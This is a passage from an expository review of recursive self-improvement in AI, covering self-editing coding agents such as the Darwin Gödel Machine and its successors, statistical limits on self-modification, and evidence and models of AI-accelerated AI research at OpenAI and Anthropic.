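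The model learns from the reward which edits tend to help, whereas GRASP's test only accepts or rejects them. At the final evaluation, the system no longer tests edits and relies on the model's judgement. A model with seven billion parameters reached 98.7 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 82.0 per cent on WebShop, a simulated shop. SkillRL, an earlier method in which a separate model writes the skills, reached 89.9 and 72.7 per cent. On questions that need a search engine, the lead was less than one point.

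Most of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from practice on the tasks rather than from skill writing. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a skill library already raised the ALFWorld score from 14.8 to 77.6 per cent. The agent also began with skills from SkillRL and example reasoning written by Claude. Still, the loop goes one step further than COMPOSER's, because practice at editing the library changes how the agent makes its next edits. ALFWorld is almost solved, so a harder task would be needed to measure how long this practice keeps helping.

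## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A skill library changes what an agent reads, but not the program that runs it, called the scaffold or harness. The scaffold is ordinary code around a language model. It supplies the model's tools and prompts, divides up the work and sets the number of attempts. A coding agent edits programs, so it can edit its own scaffold. EURISKO, which rewrote its own heuristics, was a forerunner.

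### An archive of agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Nobody can give such proofs for a practical coding agent, because the usefulness of a change, such as a new search tool, depends on the model and the tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), replaced the proof with a benchmark test.

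The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
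3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.

The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. This test is much more lenient than those in COMPOSER or GRASP. DGM can be this lenient because an archived agent uses no computation until DGM selects it, whereas a planner had to match every stored rule at every step. Most of DGM's computation goes into testing new agents rather than searching the archive.

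Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write the edits. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in existing Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent's score on the 50 tasks was probably partly luck, since DGM had picked that agent for having the highest of many noisy scores. The 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the full benchmark, because the first agent did about equally well on both.

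The successful edits were sensible engineering. They let DGM's agents view files by line and replace a piece of text instead of a whole file. They also had the agents attempt a task several times and a model choose among the attempts. This takes more computation per task, which may account for part of the gain. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that it incurred significant API costs.

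They also ran DGM with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made all the edits. Scores rose in the early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off. In another version, DGM kept no archive and always edited the newest working agent, so one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A filter that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut off that lineage, just as COMPOSER rejected rules that helped only in combination.

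### Choosing which agent to improve

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best score any of their descendants achieved. For DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on a set of SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. They also tested SICA, in which the best agent makes the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). For SICA, the correlation was 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. Even a correlation of 0.44 means an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

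Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), rates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The rating is the clade's success rate across all its tests. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A itself scores higher, but its clade's success rate is 32 per cent and B's is 56 per cent, so HGM will usually choose B as the next parent. To check this rating fairly, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The correlation was still 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when they gave more weight to agents with more test results.

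HGM, DGM and SICA all started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had up to 800 test runs. HGM's final agent solved 56.7 per cent, DGM's 53.3 and SICA's 50.0. HGM's lead over DGM is only two tasks, but its saving in computation is more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours to DGM's 1,231, though some of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

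DGM's benchmark has a different weakness as an evaluation signal from PRODIGY/EBL's filter. The benchmark may measure an agent's coding ability well enough, but that ability is only loosely related to what the agent's descendants will achieve. The clade rating predicts those achievements better, but the system can compute it only after building and testing some of the descendants.

### The shape of the curve

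Wang, Piękos and colleagues also ran HGM for longer, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a stronger first agent. The score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, half the gain of the shorter run despite ten times as many tests, although a higher starting score leaves less room to improve. On tasks from a related benchmark that HGM had not used, the gain was 5.3 points.

By late 2026, developers were using newer models and broader tests. AIDE², a system from Weco AI, rewrites the scaffold of an agent that revises other programs to raise a measurable score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every version the same dollar budget per task, so a version could not score higher just by spending more. In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The score rose from 0.703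 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

Noise alone would produce several acceptances, so seven are not clear evidence of steady progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop that accepts every proposal whose score beats the current best. If every version is equally good and the scoring errors are independent, 99 proposals still lead to 4.2 acceptances on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, for a total of 13 across the three runs. If those runs were equally long, noise alone would produce an average total of 12.6.

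The evidence of real improvement therefore comes from four other benchmarks, which AIDE² did not use in deciding what to accept. The final agent beat the first on all four, and matched or beat the human-built agent. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the second half of the run improved performance on only some tasks.

AIDE² is also less recursive than DGM. In the main run, the human-built agent, running on a stronger model, proposed all the rewrites. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the discovered agents, it also produced rewrites that passed the test. The results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to establish whether it did the job better than the human-built one.

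### Did the agents get better at improving?

DGM's comparison with a fixed editor shows that letting the editor change helped over a whole run. It doesn't show that a later agent edits better than an earlier one, because the two worked on different code. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both score zero. Any editor would raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early editor worked on the first agent and a late editor on the second, the late editor would appear far better, even though the two editors are equally good.

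A cleaner experiment gives the original and updated improvers the same starting agent and the same budget. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving and claim a better improver. Only four had run this comparison. In one of them, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

*RSIFlow* (2026) reports several versions of an improver, each applied to the same initial agent.

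| Improver | Coding | Tool use | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial agent) | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Version 0 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Version 1 | 46.3 | 31.2 | 45.0 |
| Version 2 | 67.9 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| Version 3 | 67.1 | 31.8 | 50.6 |
| Version 4 | 68.9 | 30.8 | 54.1 |

Later versions were clearly better improvers in coding and question answering. In coding, nearly all of the gain came in one jump, after which the scores levelled off. Scores in tool use hardly changed. An intelligence explosion would need such gains to continue, and five selected versions are too few to show whether they would.

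*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the improver in another way. One fixed model played a text adventure six times, and a second model, the improver, rewrote the player's instructions between attempts. An outer loop tuned the improver's own instructions. On the three games used for tuning, the average score rose from 55.0 with the untuned improver to 103.7 with the tuned one. On three new games it rose from 7.9 to 10.6, an increase of about a third. So part of what the improver learned was general, but a large part may have been specific to the games used for tuning.

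The same experiment contains a small case of the utility problem. Two methods that only stored reflections or past attempts averaged 48.9 and 50.5 on the training games, below the 55.6 averaged by a player that learned nothing. On the new games, both methods did slightly better than that player.

*Hyperagents* (2026) presents a successor to DGM that can also edit its own improvement procedure. The system added mechanisms to support its own improvement without being told to, which the paper interprets as a sign that it was improving its ability to improve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main measure in *Hyperagents*, which holds an improver fixed and scores the best agent it produces. Chen and colleagues point out that the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* moved the improver and the task agent together, so the benefit could have come from either.

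Most of the edits made by Hyperagents were still poor. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tested every new agent over 40 generations on the same ten coding tasks. In the median run, the new agents solved 17.0 per cent of the tasks on average, and only 5 per cent of generations produced an agent that solved at least four. Adding a component that learned to predict the effects of edits raised these figures to 29.5 and 45 per cent. Evidently, choosing edits better could still remove a lot of waste.

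### Keeping the knowledge and discarding the agent

Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, question whether an agent should edit itself at all. A single agent that keeps learning may accumulate redundant or conflicting lessons, and a new change can worsen its performance on earlier tasks. In their system, the agents stay fixed and only a shared store of knowledge changes. Each fresh agent attempts a task and posts what seemed to work or fail. Other agents support or challenge these claims, first within one task and then across tasks. A model condenses the surviving claims into short notes for the next generation.

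They compared this system with DGM and Hyperagents on sets of 50 tasks, over ten generations. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost of each run.

| Benchmark | Shared knowledge | Hyperagents | DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 68.0%, $126 | 52%, $190 | 58%, $281 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0%, $208 | 42%, $431 | 54%, $713 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 86.7%, $76 | 70%, $234 | not run |
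| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 82.7%, $80 | 60%, $188 | not run |

The knowledge store did better for less money on every benchmark, but it was run three times and each self-editing system only once. Its solve rates are also cumulative, because solved tasks leave the pool and the rest get another attempt in the next generation. Even without any learning, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 65 per cent chance of solving it within ten attempts.

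A better test of the knowledge used 20 new tasks per benchmark that two models had both failed in a preliminary run. Haiku's own notes raised its solve rate from 3.3 to 11.7 per cent on Polyglot and from 13.3 to 23.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Notes written by GPT-5.4-mini helped Haiku at least as much, so the knowledge in them can't depend only on the quirks of the model that wrote them.

This result weakens the case that such systems improve because they edit themselves, at least over ten generations. It fits an earlier finding in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) that the gains from automatically designed agents rarely justified the additional design and running costs. But the knowledge store is also further from recursive self-improvement, because the system does not change the procedure its designers gave it for discussing and condensing knowledge.

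### When a better score makes learning unreliable

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that self-modification can remove the conditions an agent needs for reliable learning. Their example is a learner that uses a polynomial to separate points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has, its predictions for new data become less trustworthy even as its score improves.

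The theorem depends on the VC dimension of a family of predictors, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Here, the family contains every predictor the agent could reach through its own rule for changing itself. A fixed number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever the data look like, if and only if this family's VC dimension is finite.

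The limit has to apply to the whole family of versions the agent can reach, not just to each version separately, because the agent also chooses among them. Adding memories, planners or tools to a coding agent can enlarge this family faster than the agent's tests can support.

The proof that an agent will cross this boundary assumes that its measure of success directly rewards greater flexibility. An agent rewarded only for a better score may or may not cross it. The guarantee also has to hold for the worst possible data, so an agent that has lost it may still learn well from the data it encounters in practice.

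Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a clear margin and the new version stays within a family whose capacity was capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. This also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its error starts at 30 per cent, the lowest error possible within the capped family is 10 per cent, and each change must remove at least 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes. More data would allow a higher cap and therefore more changes.

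As in the utility problem, changes that each look useful can add up to harm, and a filter can prevent it. But a planner's rules were correct and did harm because matching them took time. The theorem concerns the number of examples an agent needs, not running time, so instant matching would not help. The harm it describes is closer to overfitting, which Holder included in the general utility problem.

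In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), an agent becomes faster but loses abilities, the reverse of what happened to the planners. The paper constructs a series of updates that each raise the number of tasks the agent solves within a time limit but lower the number it could solve with unlimited time. Over the whole series, the measured score rises from 0 to some number k, while the true score falls from 2k to k. Occasionally retesting the agent with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

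### The ceiling set by a fixed model

Apart from the theoretical cases, all these systems rewrote code, prompts or notes around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous. If there is a maximum quality that a fixed model can reach with any scaffold it could build, its rewrites can't gain more in total than the distance to that maximum, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

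That maximum is an assumption, but the agents' scores do depend heavily on the underlying model. With the same code, DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored 50.0 per cent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.0 per cent using o3-mini and 59.5 per cent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the score of HGM's final agent on unseen tasks from 40.1 to 47.8 per cent. That gain of 7.7 points is larger than the 5.3 points that HGM's long run of self-editing had added on those tasks.

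The scaffold also affects performance. DGM's first agent scored 19.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no better than with the older model, so its poor tools had been keeping the newer model from scoring higher. A loop that improves only the scaffold can remove such obstacles, but its progress would slow once they were gone, even if recursive self-improvement had no inherent limit.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues saw gains shrink towards zero when agents repeatedly revised their solutions to 55 coding tasks. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. These data can't identify the cause, because programmers who worked before AI tools show the same decline, and the coding tasks that remained unsolved were fewer and harder. The researchers propose an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds capabilities to the scaffold one at a time,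 but they have not run it.

A proof that self-improvement has a ceiling would not show how high that ceiling is. Similarly, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving self-modification keeps an agent within a fixed class of abilities does not show that its future gains will be small. A plateau in DGM or its successors is therefore weak evidence of a limit on self-improvement in general. A stronger test would let the loop improve the model as well, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues left for future work because training a model takes so much computation.

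## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI companies use their current language models to help develop better ones, not just to improve the code around them. A model may write the code for an experiment, select better training data or suggest a change to the training method. People and models use the results to train a successor, and if it is better, it replaces the older model in the research. Current arguments for an intelligence explosion rely mostly on this loop.

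In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made an early case that automated AI research, not a self-transforming agent, is the direct path to an intelligence explosion. Developing AI consists of many separate tasks, and researchers can automate them one by one, using a different system for each if necessary. Each automated task makes it quicker to automate the rest. None of these systems has to edit its own code or aim to improve itself, but the loop is still recursive in Yampolskiy's sense because better AI makes the research process better at producing AI.

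Much of the automation that Drexler described has since begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the growth is better evidence of how recent the change is than of how much research AI now does.

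### What happens to the utility problem

PRODIGY/EBL and Soar added each new rule to a growing store, whereas a new AI model replaces its predecessor. Earlier models don't add to the computation needed to run the new one, so swamping can't occur in the model itself.

Replacement also limits the damage from a bad change, because the company can keep using the old model if its tests show that the new one is worse. The failed training run then costs a lot of money and yields no improvement, much like COMPOSER's result in BIN-WORLD.

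AI companies now use most of their computation to find out which methods are worth keeping, whereas in the 1980s the danger was that a system would spend too long consulting what it had learned. Researchers cannot tell from first principles whether a new training method will work, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so they have to train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

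Part of the utility problem may remain outside the model, because a company also accumulates code, data and experimental results, and an AI researcher has to find the relevant parts for each new project. Agents with 200 skills to choose from often failed to find the relevant ones, which is a simpler version of that task.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Whether this loop accelerates depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative research.

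Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI applied several statistical methods to this problem in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision, where they could compare gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Estimates for AI research in general are much more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of one that compresses more than ten years into the same time.

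Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher estimate for language models. Efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, roughly tripled each year, as did the leading companies' staff and the supply of AI chips. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff and chips gives an r of about 1, the borderline if research input grows in proportion to efficiency.

They then dropped that assumption and asked how much a more capable model adds to research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If r is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort. This requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

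Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain would be about 4 per cent per point. The researchers conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

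That conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying their method to each estimate, still assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
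| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the figure they used | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The twofold gain would not be enough in any row of the table.

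Better data could narrow this range, but the companies hold most of it. They publish little about the computation behind recent models and almost nothing about what they spend on running AI researchers. Public staff numbers include people who do no research. The method also assumes steady growth, which described the past fairly well but no longer does once a feedback loop starts. If research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold, as they may have given OpenAI's hundredfold figure, dividing by the old growth rate overestimates r.

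### Would more researchers be enough?

A value of r measured while staff and chips grew together may not apply when only the number of AI researchers grows. Suppose research effort is 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E), where L is labour, E is computation for experiments, and both start at 1. Ten times as much labour then raises research effort from 1 to only 1.8, and unlimited labour would at most double it. If labour could fully substitute for computation, so that effort was the average of the two, the same increase in labour would raise effort to 5.5.

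In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computation substitute for each other in AI research. They found that the two substitute easily in one version of their model, but that each is of little use without the other in a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these results, which Cunningham and colleagues call inconclusive.

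Forethought argues that better algorithms loosen this bottleneck. They have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps if small experiments are informative, but less so if the best new algorithms work only at large scale, as some evidence suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further does nothing. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because the supply of chips kept growing, and might have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed.

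Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI agents are good at this kind of optimisation because the result is easy to measure, so AI-aided research could progress quickly and then slow down once the easy gains are gone. The optimiser applied to itself in Yampolskiy's example followed this pattern, but a research laboratory has many different things to optimise.

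Data may be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training methods and public datasets of successive years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment used little computation by current standards, and public methods may lag behind private ones. If the pattern holds in the large companies, automating research on algorithms would speed up the smaller source of progress. AI can also work on data, though. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering existing text gives only a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help create new training material.

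### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In late 2026 the AI companies began to publish more direct evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of how well successive models predict text after pretraining. He wants developers to use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04.

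OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes many times more computation.

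If AI-aided research caused this break, it would be the most striking evidence so far of a strong feedback loop. But the record contains only losses and dates, not how much computation or research went into each model, so nobody can use it to work out how much AI contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, and Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which would be after the drop that needs explaining.

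The pseudonymous commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's record fits this explanation fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve with GPT-5.3.

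A backlog of human research would make the earlier slope too shallow and the later one too steep. Averaging the fitted lines over the two years to November 2026 is one way to allow for this. It gives a fall in loss of about 0.07 a year, still more than three times the earlier rate. Larger training runs could explain some or all of the remaining increase, so the missing figures on computation are very important.

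The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog describes this as possible but unlikely.

Even a perfectly measured loss would cover only part of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Conversely, the ECI shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet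 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The article reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Whatever the explanation, a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that AI research is going seven times faster.

### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence about the cause, from a different company. Its evaluators had access to internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that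 would prevent more of it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to recursive self-improvement.

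nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with a late-2026 entry on METR's assessment. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore come from the same change in training method, made a year later. Epoch AI found some evidence that the method matters. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around when reasoning models appeared, and the one that didn't tests models under tight restrictions that reinforcement learning has not focused on.

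This explanation is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole speed-up. The claim that AI caused none of it is harder to defend, because METR had seen internal evidence and still thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the assessment implies for each link in the loop. Better models seem to add much more research labour than Davidson had expected. Extra labour seems to raise total research effort slightly more than expected, since progress doubled without faster growth in training computation. This counts against the view that labour is almost useless without more chips, but not the milder view that a chip shortage will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Research effort also seems to produce somewhat more progress than Davidson had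 thought. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has reason to raise their estimate of this last link by more, unless other inputs also grew faster. Davidson now finds an intelligence explosion more likely, but writes that it "could still go either way".

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a doubling of research speed from a self-sustaining acceleration, using a number that works like Yudkowsky's k for the nuclear pile. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and improvements compound only if it exceeds 1. A new training method could double the pace of research without changing this number, and the number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. To tell whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would have to measure how much of each improvement carries over into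 the next generation of models, preferably over several generations.

So far there have been too few such generations. A METR note (2026), which shares two authors with the economics paper, concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, because none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it.

### Human research as a self-improving system

Human research has had a similar feedback loop for much longer, and it is the closest parallel to the utility problem outside computing. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Consistent with this, patent records showed inventors getting their first patents later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

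This burden resembles match cost, because even correct and useful knowledge takes up time. Researchers have kept it manageable by each learning a smaller part of what is known, so more of them have to cooperate on any one problem. AI systems would bear the burden differently, because every human scientist needs a separate education, while a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Training still takes more computation as there is more to learn, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each copy.

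In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steady progress needs ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

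These returns are diminishing, not negative. Growth continued because countries and companies kept adding researchers, and accumulated knowledge never made the research system as a whole perform worse, the way it did with PRODIGY/EBL in BIN-WORLD.

The figures are consistent with a high r. The number of chip researchers grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over roughly the same four decades. By the method that Cunningham and colleagues used for AI, that gives an r of about 5. Returns to chip research were therefore well above the threshold for an explosion, even though research became far less productive per person. There was no explosion because faster chips did not do the research, so improving them did little to increase the number of researchers. AI systems are now starting to do AI research, so improving them can add to the research workforce.

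In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used the history of science to argue against an intelligence explosion. In Chollet's view, science is already recursively self-improving, because it produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. It also consumes exponentially more people and money. Yet its progress is roughly linear, because each field gets harder, researchers spend more time communicating, and removing one bottleneck exposes another. Chollet expected self-improving AI to progress in the same way. Hall had also used the scientific community as an example, to argue that improvement has no ceiling. The two arguments are compatible, because linear progress can go on forever.

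A common reply, made by Yudkowsky among others, is that science has never improved scientists' brains. It has given them better instruments and theories, but each new generation of scientists starts with the same kind of brain, takes decades to train and can't be copied. An AI research loop changes the researcher itself. This difference is real, and it removes one of the bottlenecks that kept science slow, but not others, such as the time an experiment takes.

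Another reply is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did for AlphaZero's playing strength. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match the pretraining loss of the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an exponential improvement of about 2.5 times a year. But the ECI rises by a roughly constant amount each time computation is multiplied by ten, so it grows linearly when inputs grow exponentially, much as Chollet would have predicted.

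The line has since become steeper, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so Chollet was wrong if he meant that such a system can't speed up at all. But staff and chips also grew about threefold a year over much of this period. His argument would fail more completely if progress kept accelerating while staff and chips stayed constant, and no company has yet run its research that way.
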